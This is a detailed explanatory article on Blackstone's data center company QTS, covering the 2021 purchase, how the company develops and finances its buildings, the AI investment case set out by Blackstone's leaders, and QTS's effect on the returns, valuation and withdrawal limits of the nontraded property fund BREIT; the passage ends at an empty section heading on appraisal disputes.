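# QTS in Blackstone's AI Investment Case and in the Returns of Its Property Fund BREIT

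## What QTS and BREIT are, and who owns what

QTS Data Centers is an American company that builds and leases out data centers, the large buildings that house computer servers. Its main tenants are hyperscalers, the few technology companies that use data centers on the largest scale, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Funds managed by Blackstone, an investment firm with more than $1 trillion under management, bought QTS in 2021 for about $10 billion including debt. Stephen Schwarzman, Blackstone's chief executive, and Jon Gray, its president, now present QTS as the centre of the firm's investment in artificial intelligence.

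One of those funds is Blackstone Real Estate Income Trust, or BREIT, which sells its shares mainly to individual investors and is not listed on an exchange. BREIT also owns apartments, student housing and warehouses. According to BREIT's *Q2 2026 Stockholder Letter* (2026), its assets minus its debts came to $57 billion on 30 June 2026. Between late 2022 and early 2024, investors asked to withdraw more money than BREIT's rules allowed, and QTS has since become its largest holding. QTS therefore features in arguments about both whether AI spending is a bubble and why BREIT recovered. Much of the confusion in both arguments comes from quoting a figure for one owner or date as if it applied to another.

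### What QTS sells

Chad Williams founded QTS in Kansas in 2003 or 2005 (accounts differ) and took it public in 2013. When it agreed to be sold to Blackstone, QTS had more than 7 million square feet of data centers in North America and Europe, and its customers included ordinary companies and government bodies as well as hyperscalers (QTS, 2021).

Floor area is a poor measure of a data center, so the industry counts megawatts, the electric power a building can deliver to the machines inside it. Bisnow's *Blackstone Paid $3B To Buy Out CEO Of Data Center Arm QTS*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says QTS grew from 400 megawatts to 3,000 between the purchase and mid-2025. BREIT's *Behind the Deal*, a sales document, gives a sixteenfold rise in leased megawatts from August 2021 to June 2026, including leases that have not yet begun. BREIT also calls QTS the largest data center company in the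 world by leased megawatts, relying partly on Blackstone's own data. In a letter to private equity firms, the Senate Banking Committee placed QTS among the three largest providers, which is the safer description.

A hyperscaler usually rents a whole building, or several, for a decade or more. QTS provides the land, the building, the power connection and the cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers and chips. Such leases are often "triple-net": on top of the rent, the tenant pays the property taxes, the insurance and the upkeep. Pascus (2026), in *Blackstone, Amazon Web Services Sign $5B Data Center Deal*, reported a recent case in which Amazon's cloud division will lease 13 properties back from a Blackstone trust on triple-net terms. (That trust is neither QTS nor BREIT.)

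For the landlord, a lease of this kind is rather like a long bond issued by the tenant. Rent arrives on a schedule, and the tenant pays most of the running costs. Lenders treat it that way too. In July 2025, seven banks lent QTS $1.5 billion against two data centers in Atlanta and Richmond, each fully leased to a single tenant, according to Bisnow. The tenant bears the loss if the chips inside go out of date. The landlord bears the risk that the tenant stops paying, or leaves at the end of the term and no one else wants such a specialised building at the same rent. BREIT lists defaults by tenants with net leases on large properties among the risks to its results.

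### The 2021 purchase and the reasons for it

Blackstone and QTS announced the deal on 7 June 2021. The buyers offered $78 a share in cash, 21% above the last closing price, and QTS had 40 days to look for a better bid. Shareholders approved the sale on 26 August (QTS, 2021), and it closed on 31 August.

At least four different sums circulate as the price, and they are compatible:

- About $10 billion is the value of the whole company, including the debt that the buyers took over.
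- Figures of $6.5 billion to $6.7 billion appear to be for the shares alone. Bisnow's *BREIT Logs Best Performance In 3 Years* has Blackstone paying roughly $6.5 billion in a deal that valued QTS at $10 billion with debt.
- "Over $4 billion" is the equity that the Blackstone funds put in, according to Blackstone's *Greg Blank and Mike Forman on the Explosive Demand for Data Centers* (2022). New borrowing presumably covered most of the gap between that and the price of the shares.
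- $3.2 billion is what BREIT gives as its part of the purchase, for a 33% interest. A third of $10 billion is about that much, so this figure must include debt. If BREIT supplied a third of the equity as well, its own outlay was nearer $1.4 billion.

Blackstone did not give artificial intelligence as a reason for the deal at the time. Greg Blank, of its infrastructure business, said in the June announcement that QTS fitted one of the firm's "highest conviction themes – data proliferation", and that funds with no end date suited a company needing so much investment. Tyler Henritze, then head of American acquisitions for Blackstone's real estate business, spoke of "the rapid digitalization of data". Blackstone (2021) cited data proliferation again when the deal closed.

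Blank and his real estate colleague Mike Forman gave the fullest account in the February 2022 interview. Forman argued that the world had created more data in three years than in all earlier history, that this data has to be stored in physical buildings, and that demand for those buildings would grow at double-digit rates for a decade. He said QTS had land and plans but had lacked the capital to use them, which Blackstone could supply. Blank added that digital infrastructure should hold up well when inflation and interest rates were rising. Neither mentioned AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, fifteen months after the purchase closed.

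According to the public record, Blackstone bought QTS for cloud computing and data storage, and AI demand came afterwards, though Blackstone's people may have discussed AI in private. BREIT's 2026 sales document still makes the older argument, including the claim about three years of data, under the heading "It's Not Just AI!"

When Blackstone's funds bought QTS in 2021, it was not obvious that they had the better of the deal. Nareit (2021), the trade body for listed property companies, quoted Nick Del Deo, an analyst at the research firm MoffettNathanson, who said that enthusiasm for data centers had "never been higher" and that QTS seemed to have "waited for an appealing time to monetize the business". The purchase and the later building programme are separate decisions, which matters for judging the investment now. The funds bought QTS before the AI boom. BREIT reports putting $9 billion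 into data centers under development in the year to June 2026, when the boom was well under way, nearly three times its share of the original price.

### Who owns QTS now

Three Blackstone funds bought QTS together: BREIT, Blackstone Infrastructure Partners and Blackstone Property Partners (BPP, a property fund for institutions). Press accounts often name only BREIT and the infrastructure fund, probably because the June 2021 announcement did so. The closing announcement names all three.

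BREIT is therefore a minority owner. Its interest has risen from 33% at the purchase to 35.4% on 30 June 2026, and the other Blackstone vehicles hold most of the rest. BREIT's published figures sometimes differ by amounts too small to matter. For example, one filing from the spring of 2025 gives both 35.7% and 35.4%.

QTS has become a much larger part of BREIT's property portfolio. According to BREIT, it made up 12.3% of the value of BREIT's real estate at the end of 2024, 19.6% on 30 November 2025 and 22.5% on 31 March 2026. Three months later it made up 26.1%. BREIT's stake in QTS hardly grew over those eighteen months, so the stake must have become more valuable through new construction, higher valuations or both. These percentages are shares of property value before debt, not of the $57 billion that belongs to BREIT's investors.

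BREIT usually quotes QTS's figures at "100% ownership", meaning for the whole company. For example, it quotes $30 billion for the projects QTS has committed to build, but BREIT's own share is about $10.6 billion. QTS also holds about 10,000 acres for future building, which BREIT estimates could eventually support projects costing $120 billion. In a note to that estimate, BREIT warns that Blackstone could allocate those opportunities to its other vehicles "instead of to QTS or BREIT".

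"Blackstone's data centers" is a wider category still. CRE Daily's *Blackstone Leans Into AI, Data Centers for Record Q2 Gains* reported that the firm internally valued its whole data center business at $185 billion in mid-2026. Besides QTS, that business includes the newly listed trust that made the Amazon deal and other Blackstone funds that own data centers. Simpson Thacher's *Blackstone to Sell Interest in Three Northern Virginia Data Centers* (2026) describes such funds selling a stake in buildings worth $7.8 billion. BREIT's own data centers also include slightly more than QTS, because the fund separately owns a few buildings in Virginia that it leases as powered shells, with electricity connected and little else.

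Williams stayed on as chief executive after the takeover and kept shares in QTS until 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone's AI Powerhouse Goes On Without Its $3 Billion Man* (2025) reports that his exit was announced that March with less than a month's notice, and mentions differences of opinion behind the scenes. Blackstone reportedly paid $3 billion for his shares as part of his departure. This payment, which Bloomberg first reported on 17 July 2025 from anonymous sources, is separate from the price of the 2021 takeover. By then Bloomberg was describing QTS as a $60 billion company. Two QTS executives, David Robey and Tag Greason, replaced Williams as joint chief executives. In October 2025 he was starting a company to advise data centers on energy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Behind Blackstone's Data Center Bet Readies Next Act* (2025).

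### How BREIT sets its price and pays investors back

BREIT is a real estate investment trust (REIT), a company that pools investors' money to own property. A REIT must pay out at least 90% of its taxable income each year, and in return it owes little or no corporate tax. Most well-known REITs trade on a stock exchange, but BREIT is "nontraded". It sells shares directly to investors once a month, with a minimum purchase of $2,500 for most share classes, and in practice investors can sell them only back to BREIT.

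BREIT's shares have no market price, so the fund prices them using net asset value (NAV), the estimated value of everything it owns minus what it owes. New investors pay the previous month's NAV per share plus any sales charge, and departing investors receive the same NAV per share, less 2% if they have held their shares for under a year. If the estimate is too high, departing investors receive too much at the expense of those who stay, and if it is too low, the reverse happens.

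Blackstone estimates NAV itself. BREIT's prospectus *Supplement No. 2 Dated May 15, 2025* (2025) makes the Blackstone subsidiary that manages the fund "ultimately and solely responsible" for the figure. Each month the manager projects the income from each property, adds an assumed sale price at the end, and discounts the total to today's money. An independent valuation firm reviews the property values for reasonableness, and outside appraisers value every property once a year. For data centers in April 2025, the manager used a discount rate of 7.7% a year and assumed an eventual sale at a capitalization rate (yearly net rent divided by price) of 6.1%. The manager earns 1.25% of NAV a year, and a Blackstone affiliate takes 12.5% of the total return in years when that return exceeds 5%, so a higher estimate means higher fees. This is a conflict of interest, although the outside reviews limit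 it and the arrangement is normal for funds of this type.

NAV can differ widely from the figures in BREIT's financial statements. BREIT's *Offering Terms* show that on 30 September 2025 NAV was $53.0 billion, while shareholders' equity under standard accounting rules was $23.6 billion. Under those rules, BREIT writes down most buildings every year and does not count any rise in their market value. QTS is an extreme case. In March 2025 the accounts carried BREIT's whole interest at $771 million, after an $827 million loss on it that quarter. The loss may be connected with Williams's exit, which QTS announced in the same quarter, but the timing alone does not prove it. Neither NAV nor the accounting value shows what the stake would sell for, and QTS has had no daily share price since it left the stock exchange in 2021.

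The same terms limit BREIT's share buybacks to 2% of NAV a month and 5% a calendar quarter, or about $1.1 billion and $2.9 billion at its NAV of $57 billion. If investors use the full 2% in both January and February, only about 1% remains for March. The caps are a permanent feature of the fund rather than an emergency measure. Goodwin's *A Better Liquidity Feature for Non-Traded REITs* (2023) traces them to guidance from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Under that guidance, quarterly limits help keep a repurchase plan from counting as a tender offer, a public bid for shares that triggers stricter rules. The caps also spare the fund from having to sell buildings in a hurry.

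When requests exceed a cap, everyone receives the same fraction of what they asked for. If investors ask for 4% of NAV in a month when 2% is available, each gets half. They must apply again for the rest, according to Blue Vault (2022), a research firm that follows nontraded funds. BREIT's board can make exceptions in investors' favour, as it has in the past, but it can also buy back fewer shares than the caps allow, or none, so investors aren't guaranteed even the 2%.

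## How Blackstone expects to profit from QTS, and what its leaders say

QTS collects rent from its existing data centers, but Blackstone expects to make most of its profit from QTS by building new ones. On an October 2025 call, Barclays analyst Benjamin Budish asked whether the returns on Blackstone's data centers come from rent, rising valuations or something else (Blackstone, 2025). Gray replied that the "vast majority" come from building and leasing. He said the profit is the difference between what a project costs and what it is worth once stabilized, meaning finished, leased and paying its expected rent.

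This is a property developer's profit, with the unusual feature that the tenant signs up before most of the money goes in.

### From empty land to a finished building

QTS starts with land and access to electricity, and the electricity is harder to get. According to BREIT's sales document, a new power supply takes five to seven years or more to get, and some critical components take over three years. On the July 2026 call, which Blackstone (2026) also transcribed, Gray said that the firm's data center companies held sites for 15 gigawatts (15,000 megawatts) with permits and access to power. He thought those sites could support $200 billion of buildings. The companies' spending at this stage is at risk because no tenant has committed, but it should be small compared with the cost of construction.

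Gray told Budish that Blackstone insists on a lease of 15 to 20 years with an investment-grade tenant, one that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. When such a tenant signs, "that's when you start to deploy capital at real scale," he said. AltsWire, which covers alternative investments, reported that tenants had leased all of QTS's pipeline, then worth $25 billion, on such terms. According to the property news service CoStar, BREIT describes those tenants as "predominantly" investment-grade, so the rule seems to have exceptions.

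QTS builds largely with borrowed money, which lenders supply because they can see from the signed lease where the repayments will come from. In a summer 2026 video published by Blackstone, Gray said a one-gigawatt data center costs $15 billion and the chips inside it cost $35 billion. The tenant buys the chips, so the landlord pays less than a third of the total.

Once a building is earning rent, its owners can sell it, or keep it and borrow against its higher value. QTS has borrowed this way several times. In July 2026 the rating agency KBRA (2026) gave a preliminary A+ rating to up to $3.6 billion of debt backed by 12 finished QTS data centers, five of them newly built. Borrowing returns cash to the owners without a sale, but it also means that no buyer has tested the valuation.

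### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative and are not QTS's own. Suppose a building costs $1 billion and earns $80 million a year in net rent, a yield on cost of 8%. The owner borrowed $600 million and put in $400 million. The building's value is its rent divided by the capitalization rate that buyers demand:

| Cap rate | Value of the building | Gain or loss on cost | Gain or loss on the owner's $400 million |
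|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1% | $1.31 billion | +$311 million | +78% |
| 6.5% | $1.23 billion | +$231 million | +58% |
| 7.5% | $1.07 billion | +$67 million | +17% |
| 8.0% | $1.00 billion | nil | nil |
| 9.0% | $0.89 billion | −$111 million | −28% |

The profit margin on cost is the yield on cost divided by the cap rate, minus one. With an 8% yield on cost and a 6.5% cap rate, that is 8 ÷ 6.5 − 1, or 23%. The owner supplied only 40% of the money but keeps all of the gain, so borrowing multiplies the margin by 2.5, to about 58%. Borrowing multiplies losses by the same amount. If the project takes three years, a 58% gain is about 16% a year before Blackstone's fees.

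Borrowing 60% is realistic for finished buildings. CRE Daily's *Data Centers Power Record $3.46B Blackstone Deal* describes ten QTS data centers worth $5.62 billion that carried a $3.46 billion loan, or 62% of their value. Construction loans may cover a larger or smaller share.

Construction cost matters as much as the cap rate. If construction runs 10% over budget and the owner has to provide the extra $100 million, the gain at a 6.5% cap rate falls to $131 million on $500 million of equity. That is a 26% return, less than half the return without the overrun. The tenant agreed to the rent before construction began, so the owner pays for any overrun unless the lease passes it on.

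An owner who keeps the building also does reasonably well. If the loan's interest rate is 6%, the owner pays $36 million of the rent in interest each year and keeps $44 million, an 11% annual return on the original equity. The owner could also take out a new loan for 62% of the building's $1.23 billion value, repay the old one, and have about $160 million left over.

The funds can also record a gain before a building opens. Michael Chae, Blackstone's chief financial officer, said on the July 2026 call that "leasing momentum" had driven the rise in QTS's value that quarter. So the funds appear to count part of the development profit when a tenant signs, which can be years before the rent starts.

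It is harder to find out what QTS actually earns on its building costs. BREIT reports a related measure, the "estimated development margin". BREIT's *QTS Data Centers* defines this as a project's estimated value on stabilization minus its total cost, divided by that cost. In the example it would be 23%. The margin uses Blackstone's own estimate of the finished value, so it depends on the assumed cap rate as well as the rent. BREIT calls the margins "attractive" in its June 2026 sales document. Gray did not give a yield on cost to Budish or on the July 2026 call.

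His public remarks on building costs are too imprecise to fill the gap. He has put the cost at $15 billion a gigawatt, but his other round numbers imply a cost of between $13 billion and $17 billion. That range is about as wide as the whole profit margin in the example.

### What a buyer paid

One large sale, though not of QTS buildings, gives a better idea of what finished buildings are worth. *Blackstone scores $3.5B in sale of NoVa data center stakes* (Walter-Warner, 2026) reported that Digital Realty, a listed data center company, agreed in June 2026 to buy Blackstone's stake in three Northern Virginia buildings that the two firms had been developing together since 2023.

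In its press release, Digital Realty valued the three buildings at $7.8 billion, including debt and the money still needed to finish them, at a cap rate of "over 6.5%". Three investment-grade hyperscalers have leased all 288 megawatts for 15 years, with rent rising 3.6% a year. Blackstone's funds received $3.5 billion for an average interest of 64%, with $1.2 billion in cash and $2.3 billion in Digital Realty shares. About two-thirds of the proceeds therefore still depended on how the stock market valued data centers.

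Schwarzman told analysts in July that Blackstone had sold a stake in leased, unfinished data centers at a "multibillion-dollar gain", evidently meaning this deal. A rough calculation supports him:

- At Gray's $15 billion a gigawatt, 288 megawatts would cost about $4.3 billion to build. The buildings are worth $3.5 billion more than that, and 64% of the difference is $2.2 billion.
- A 6.5% cap rate on $7.8 billion implies rent of about $510 million a year. The yield on cost would then be nearly 12%, well above the 8% in the example.

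This estimate depends on how Gray counted power. The 288 megawatts cover only the power that reaches the tenants' machines, while Gray may have been counting all the power a site draws. If a quarter of that power goes to cooling and other overhead, the buildings cost closer to $5.8 billion and the yield on cost is about 9%. Blackstone's share of the gain would then be about $1.3 billion, which is hard to call multibillion. In either case, the project appears to have been very profitable, and the terms suggest that the development model can work as Gray describes. The terms do not establish QTS's margins, because Blackstone chose which buildings to sell, and those buildings are in the world's largest data center market.

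The price is also a useful check on BREIT's valuations. In April 2025 BREIT assumed that it could eventually sell its data centers at a cap rate of 6.1%. For the same rent, that gives a value almost 7% higher than Digital Realty's 6.5% does. The comparison isn't exact, because the buildings and dates are different, BREIT's assumption is about sales years away, and a buyer of unfinished buildings might reasonably want a discount.

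### A listed company to buy finished buildings

Developers that want to sell data centers need buyers, but few investors are set up to own buildings worth billions of dollars each. In a talk to clients in May 2026, Gray said there was "no natural home" for the data centers now going up (Blackstone, 2026). Blackstone had just created a buyer, Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust (BXDC), which listed that month to buy newly built, stabilized data centers. It raised $2 billion as a "blind pool", meaning investors bought shares before knowing which buildings their money would go into.

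BXDC is a separate company from QTS, which has not returned to the stock market. QTS's owners take the risks of development in the hope of a large gain. BXDC buys finished buildings at roughly their full value and earns rent from them, so its shareholders get none of QTS's development profit.

Schwarzman said in July that the market for owning such buildings could reach $1 trillion. Gray expected some of the supply to come from the hyperscalers, which have many data centers on their books and need cash for new ones. The $5 billion joint venture with Amazon that Pascus reported in November fits this prediction. Amazon leases the buildings back, so it can keep using them while BXDC invests in the property.

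BXDC could help QTS indirectly, because more buyers for finished buildings should lower cap rates. The worked example shows how much a small change in the cap rate is worth to a developer. But BXDC is still small. If it borrowed 60% of the purchase price, the $2 billion from its share sale would buy $5 billion of property, under 3% of what Blackstone says its data center business is worth. If BXDC bought from QTS, Blackstone would manage both the buyer and the seller, so the price would be weaker evidence of value than the one Digital Realty paid.

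### What the leaders have said

Blackstone's leaders were praising QTS's results well before they described the firm as a way to invest in AI. In October 2023 Gray called QTS the firm's largest source of appreciation. By July 2024 Blackstone's leaders were making larger claims. *Blackstone claims a data center portfolio of $55bn* (Oladimeji, 2024) quotes Schwarzman comparing the consequences of AI to those of Thomas Edison's light bulb, and the construction of data centers to that of the electric grid. Schwarzman's comparison is about how much AI will matter, not how much of the benefit will go to data center owners. Gray tries to answer that second question in his account of costs and values.

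In May 2026 Gray told clients that Blackstone expected to sign leases for six gigawatts of data center capacity during the year. That figure covers the whole firm and counts leases rather than finished buildings. According to BREIT's sales document, about 13.4 gigawatts were leased in the United States in 2025. Gray estimated that the six gigawatts would involve $100 billion of data centers, plus $200 billion of chips that the tenants would buy, and said that the spending would not all happen in 2026. In July Schwarzman said that the firm expected to lease over three times as much capacity as in any previous year.

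He also said in July that AI-related investments were the most significant driver of Blackstone's results. Those investments include data centers, power companies, and stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. He ended by saying that Blackstone's own stock was "on sale" and was one of the cheapest ways to take part. These calls are partly sales pitches, so their forecasts deserve more caution than the completed deals.

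Blackstone's leaders give slightly different accounts of how the strategy began. In the summer 2026 video, Gray said that it "really started when we bought QTS", and that large technology companies began asking QTS for more computing space after ChatGPT came out. By his account, Blackstone noticed the AI boom through a company it already owned. Schwarzman's account starts earlier. In October 2026 he recalled a 2015 conversation with Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and he often mentions the money he gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018 for a college of computing.

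Both accounts can be true, but Gray's fits better with the reasons Blackstone gave in 2021, which did not include AI.

Gray's main argument for continuing is scarcity. In July Devin Ryan, an analyst at Citizens Bank, asked whether new projects would earn as much as existing ones, given that high returns attract competitors. Gray answered that this cycle was different because chips, power and permits are so hard to get that supply cannot catch up. Developers also can't easily build first and look for tenants later, as they do with apartments in Miami, because each data center is so large and closely tailored to its user. He said returns on new projects had not fallen.

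The first half of that argument is persuasive, at least for companies that already have sites with power. But scarcity raises costs as well as rents. BREIT's own document says that prime land prices "have soared" and that a shortage of workers is making development more expensive. QTS is partly protected where it bought land years ago, but anyone selling it land now will want a share of the gain.

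### How large the bet is, and how central

Schwarzman put the firm's data centers at $55 billion in July 2024. A year later, Bisnow's *Blackstone's QTS Lands $1.5B Loan To Refinance Data Center Properties* put them at more than $70 billion. Blackstone's own total was $130 billion at the start of 2026, $185 billion in July and about $200 billion by October. Blackstone has not broken this growth down, but a partial breakdown can be worked out.

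In 2024 Blackstone bought AirTrunk, the largest data center company in the Asia-Pacific region, for $16 billion. That purchase roughly accounts for the first increase, from $55 billion to $70 billion, but for only about a ninth of the growth since July 2024.

Rising values for older buildings probably account for less of Blackstone's gains on QTS than the headlines suggest. According to CRE Daily, the ten QTS data centers behind the $3.46 billion loan had gained 18% in value since their previous refinancing in 2021. Some in New Jersey and Texas had more than doubled in value, while others in oversupplied areas had lost value.

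That leaves new construction, including the gains Blackstone expects from it. QTS had a development pipeline of about $1 billion when Blackstone's funds bought it, and Bisnow reports that the pipeline had reached $25 billion by mid-2025. But spending alone can't easily explain the $55 billion increase in the firm-wide total in the first half of 2026. BREIT invested $5.7 billion in data center development in those six months. If all of that went to QTS and the other owners invested in proportion to their stakes, the total invested in QTS was about $16 billion. Blackstone's other data center companies were building too, but the size of the gap suggests that the firm-wide total also includes higher valuations, or money not yet spent on projects with newly signed leases. Schwarzman said the total includes "facilities under construction" but didn't explain how Blackstone counts them.

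Industrial Info Resources' *Blackstone Upbeat on Long-Term Outlook for U.S. Data Centers* counts nearly $150 billion of American projects by Blackstone and its subsidiaries, but this estimate combines active projects with proposed ones.

Whether data centers are "central" to Blackstone depends on the measure. One report ties about 7% of the firm's assets to AI infrastructure. That would be around $95 billion of the $1.35 trillion Blackstone managed in mid-2026, or about half of the $185 billion that Schwarzman said the data centers alone were worth. The two figures are probably compatible, because the $185 billion is the full value of the buildings, including the part financed with debt, while assets under management are mostly investors' own money. Either way, Blackstone has larger businesses. Its credit business manages nearly $550 billion, and Chae said in July that warehouses, rather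 than data centers, were the firm's largest real estate exposure.

Data centers are much more important to Blackstone's recent gains, and on this measure "central" is a fair description. Chae said QTS was the largest contributor to appreciation in the second quarter of 2026 in infrastructure, in real estate and across the whole firm. Nine of the ten largest increases in value were in AI-related holdings.

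Some of these gains already bring Blackstone cash, even though its funds have not sold QTS. Blackstone's performance fees from BREIT, which are based on estimated values, nearly tripled in the second quarter from a year earlier. Its traditional funds generally have to sell investments before the firm collects its share of the profit, and that money has come in more slowly. *Blackstone Q3 earnings* (Almazora, 2026) reported that distributable earnings, the profit available to pay out to Blackstone's shareholders, fell 9% in the third quarter of 2026 because sales had stalled.

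## How much QTS contributed to BREIT's recovery

BREIT began meeting every withdrawal request again in February 2024, its returns improved in 2025, and from February 2026 it took in more money than investors asked to withdraw. QTS probably did little to end the withdrawal limits, but it seems to explain most of the improvement in returns. BREIT's letters to shareholders don't include a figure for its contribution, however.

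### The withdrawal limits

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and shares in listed property companies lost about a quarter of their value, while BREIT reported a gain of 8.4%. Investors who wanted to own less property could therefore withdraw from BREIT at a price that had not fallen. GlobeSt's *Blackstone's BREIT Rebounds With Data Center Push* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that many investors in Asia also withdrew money to cover investments made with borrowed funds after property markets there plunged.

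BREIT reached its withdrawal caps within weeks. In October 2022 the fund let investors withdraw about 2.7% of NAV, although its monthly cap is 2%. They withdrew another 2% in November, which left only 0.3% for December under the 5% quarterly cap. Requests stayed high in the new quarter because investors who had received only part of their money applied again. In January 2023 investors asked for $5.3 billion and got about a quarter of it. Requests at such times overstate how much investors want to withdraw, because someone who expects to receive a quarter of what they request has a reason to ask for four times what they want.

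That month Blackstone announced that the University of California would invest $4 billion in BREIT, and the university later added $500 million. Blackstone promised the university a minimum return of 11.25% a year after fees over six years. Blackstone backed this promise on the original $4 billion with $1 billion of its own BREIT shares, and its liability is limited to those shares. BREIT's other investors do not pay for the promise.

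Blackstone's promise of 11.25% a year for six years now looks expensive for the firm. That rate compounds to a total return of 90%, but BREIT returned about 18% from January 2023 to October 2026. It would have to earn about 25% a year until the end of 2028 to reach 90%. If it earns 10% a year instead, the university's $4 billion investment will end about $1.8 billion short of the promised amount, and the shares Blackstone pledged will be worth about $1.4 billion.

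BREIT also sold property to raise cash. In December 2022 it agreed to sell its share of two Las Vegas casino resorts, the MGM Grand and Mandalay Bay, for about $1.3 billion. In 2023 it sold a self-storage business for $2.2 billion. It kept its stake in QTS, which needed money for construction.

According to GlobeSt, BREIT met all withdrawal requests in February 2024 for the first time since October 2022. The March date in other accounts is probably the date of the announcement, since BREIT reports each month's withdrawals after the month ends. BREIT's returns were still poor then, and QTS made up only 12.3% of its property even at the end of 2024. The limits on withdrawals ended because investors asked for less money and BREIT had raised cash.

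### Returns since 2022

These returns are for BREIT's Class I shares, which carry no sales charge. They are calculated after fees and with distributions reinvested. BREIT's figures come from its *Fact Card* (2026).

| Period | BREIT | Listed US property companies | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8.4% | −25% | −18% |
| 2023 | −0.5% | 11% | 26% |
| 2024 | 2.0% | 5% | 25% |
| 2025 | 8.1% | 2.3% | almost 18% |
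| First half of 2026 | 5.2% | 17.6% | about 10% |

The comparisons for 2025 are from Bisnow. Those for 2026 are from BREIT, which uses a slightly different index of listed property companies.

The 2025 result was BREIT's best in three years. The Real Deal's *Blackstone’s real estate fund delivers more than 8% annual gain* (2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, attributes this mainly to data centers, particularly QTS. Returns improved further in 2026, reaching 10.3% in the year to June.

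Whether BREIT has done better than listed property depends on the starting date. From the beginning of 2022 to mid-2026, BREIT returned about 25% and listed companies about 5%. From the beginning of 2023, listed companies returned about 40% and BREIT about 15%. BREIT's lead over the longer period therefore comes from 2022, when its managers reported a gain while the stock market value of similar assets fell by a quarter.

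BREIT prefers to measure its returns from its launch in 2017. On that basis, its annual return was 72% higher than that of listed property companies at the end of 2025, 36% higher in June 2026 and 55% higher in September. BREIT's own annual return stayed at 9.3% or 9.4% throughout, so almost all of the change in the gap came from listed property companies' share prices.

BREIT's three-year return is lower than its recent one. It averaged 4.4% a year to June 2026, which is about what BREIT pays out in distributions, so the shares hardly changed in value over the three years. Investors who bought through brokers often did worse. In the year to October 2026, Class I shares returned 9.8%, but Class S-2 shares, which are sold through brokers, returned 5.4% to investors who paid the full sales charge.

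The improvement has stalled. BREIT returned 1.2% in July 2026, 0.6% in August, 0.1% in September and nothing in October, which ended a run of 21 positive months. Rising interest rates are a likely cause. According to BREIT, the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds rose from 4.2% to 5.3% in the year to September, and higher rates reduce what buyers will pay for a property with a given rent.

Investors had meanwhile started to come back. Subscriptions exceeded withdrawal requests in each month from February to June 2026, and the second quarter was the first net-positive one in nearly four years. BREIT's *2025 Year-End Shareholder Letter* (2026) offered anyone who invested by 1 April bonus shares worth 1% of their subscription, at Blackstone's expense. But subscriptions still exceeded withdrawal requests in May and June, after the offer had ended, so the bonus cannot fully explain investors'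 return.

NAV grew modestly in the third quarter, from $56.6 billion in June to $57.7 billion in September. Slightly more than half of the increase came from new shares, some of which went to existing investors who reinvested their distributions.

### Why data centers take up more of the fund

Data centers made up 1% of BREIT's property in 2020, 13% at the end of 2024, 21% at the end of 2025, 27% in mid-2026 and 31% by 31 October 2026. QTS accounts for nearly all of this.

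Much of the increase comes from new investment. BREIT put $5.8 billion into data center projects in 2025 and another $5.7 billion in the first half of 2026. It also sold or agreed to sell about $7 billion of other property in the first nine months of 2026. Its total assets fell from $105 billion to $103 billion between December and October, while its data center holdings grew.

BREIT's monthly NAV calculations show the same shift. In April 2025, BREIT owned $89.6 billion of property in businesses it controls, and its share of property in part-owned companies, including QTS, was $29.4 billion. A year later the figures were $83.2 billion and $41.2 billion.

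These sums come to $119 billion and about $124 billion, well above the total assets that BREIT advertises. The most likely explanation is that the advertised total counts part-owned companies after subtracting their debts, while the NAV calculation counts their property before debt. This difference affects estimates of the size of BREIT's holding in QTS.

### An estimate of QTS's contribution

In its year-end letter, BREIT calls data centers the "largest driver of recent performance", without giving a number. It is possible to make a rough estimate from the percentages:

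- At the end of 2024, QTS was 12.3% of BREIT's property. If the property was worth about $119 billion, as it was the following April, the holding was worth $14.6 billion.
- In June 2026, QTS was 26.1%. On a total of about $125 billion, that is $32.6 billion, an increase of $18 billion.
- BREIT put in $11.5 billion over those 18 months, which leaves about $6.5 billion as a gain in value.

BREIT's shares returned nearly 14% over the same period, and roughly half of that was distributions. The rest came from a rise in the share price, worth about $3.6 billion after fees. On this estimate, QTS gained more in dollars than BREIT's shares did, and the rest of the portfolio at best held its value. QTS probably contributed less to the distributions, because apartments and warehouses already earn rent while many of QTS's newest buildings do not.

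The $6.5 billion gain could easily be off by a couple of billion. It would be smaller if QTS also borrowed for construction and BREIT left that borrowing out of the $11.5 billion, or if the percentages refer to BREIT's advertised total. But if the percentages do refer to that total, the holding's value rose by about $5.5 billion in the first half of 2026, less than the $5.7 billion that BREIT invested. QTS would then have gained nothing, even though Blackstone's chief financial officer was calling it the largest source of appreciation in the firm's real estate business at the time.

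It is fair to say that QTS accounts for most of the rise in BREIT's share price since 2024, but it probably doesn't account for most of BREIT's return.

### What a fall in QTS's value would do

Because BREIT borrows, a fall in QTS's value reduces NAV by a larger percentage than QTS's share of BREIT's property suggests. The table shows the effect of a 10% fall in the value of QTS's property, using June 2026 figures and both possible asset totals. The lower total is 97% of the advertised $104 billion because it excludes the loans and other debt investments that make up 3% of BREIT's assets. QTS's percentage also excludes them.

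| | Property of $101 billion | Property of $125 billion |
|---|---|---|
| BREIT's QTS holding (26.1%) | $26.3 billion | $32.6 billion |
| Loss from a 10% fall | $2.6 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Loss as a share of $57 billion NAV | 4.6% | 5.7% |

Without the 97% adjustment, the figure is 4.8%. The calculation assumes that QTS's debts and the value of BREIT's other property stay the same, and it ignores lower performance fees, which would slightly reduce the loss. A 10% rise in value would add the same amounts. Either change is about as large as a year's distributions. The exposure has grown since June, and for all of BREIT's data centers at the end of October the range is 5.3% to 6.7%.

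It would not take a collapse in demand to produce a 10% fall. Consider a building whose rent grows 3% a year and whose owner expects to sell it after ten years. Value it as BREIT valued its data centers in April 2025, with a discount rate of 7.7% and a sale at a 6.1% cap rate. Then make two changes:

- Raising the cap rate at sale to 6.5%, about what Digital Realty paid for Blackstone's buildings in Virginia, lowers the value by 3.6%.
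- Raising the discount rate by one percentage point, roughly the rise in Treasury yields over the past year, lowers it by 7%.

Together they take off 10%. A valuer doesn't have to raise the discount rate by as much as Treasury yields rise, and higher expected rents could offset some of the effect. But if the discount rate doesn't change while Treasury yields rise by a percentage point, it includes a smaller premium for the risk of owning a data center.

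### The dispute over BREIT's appraisals

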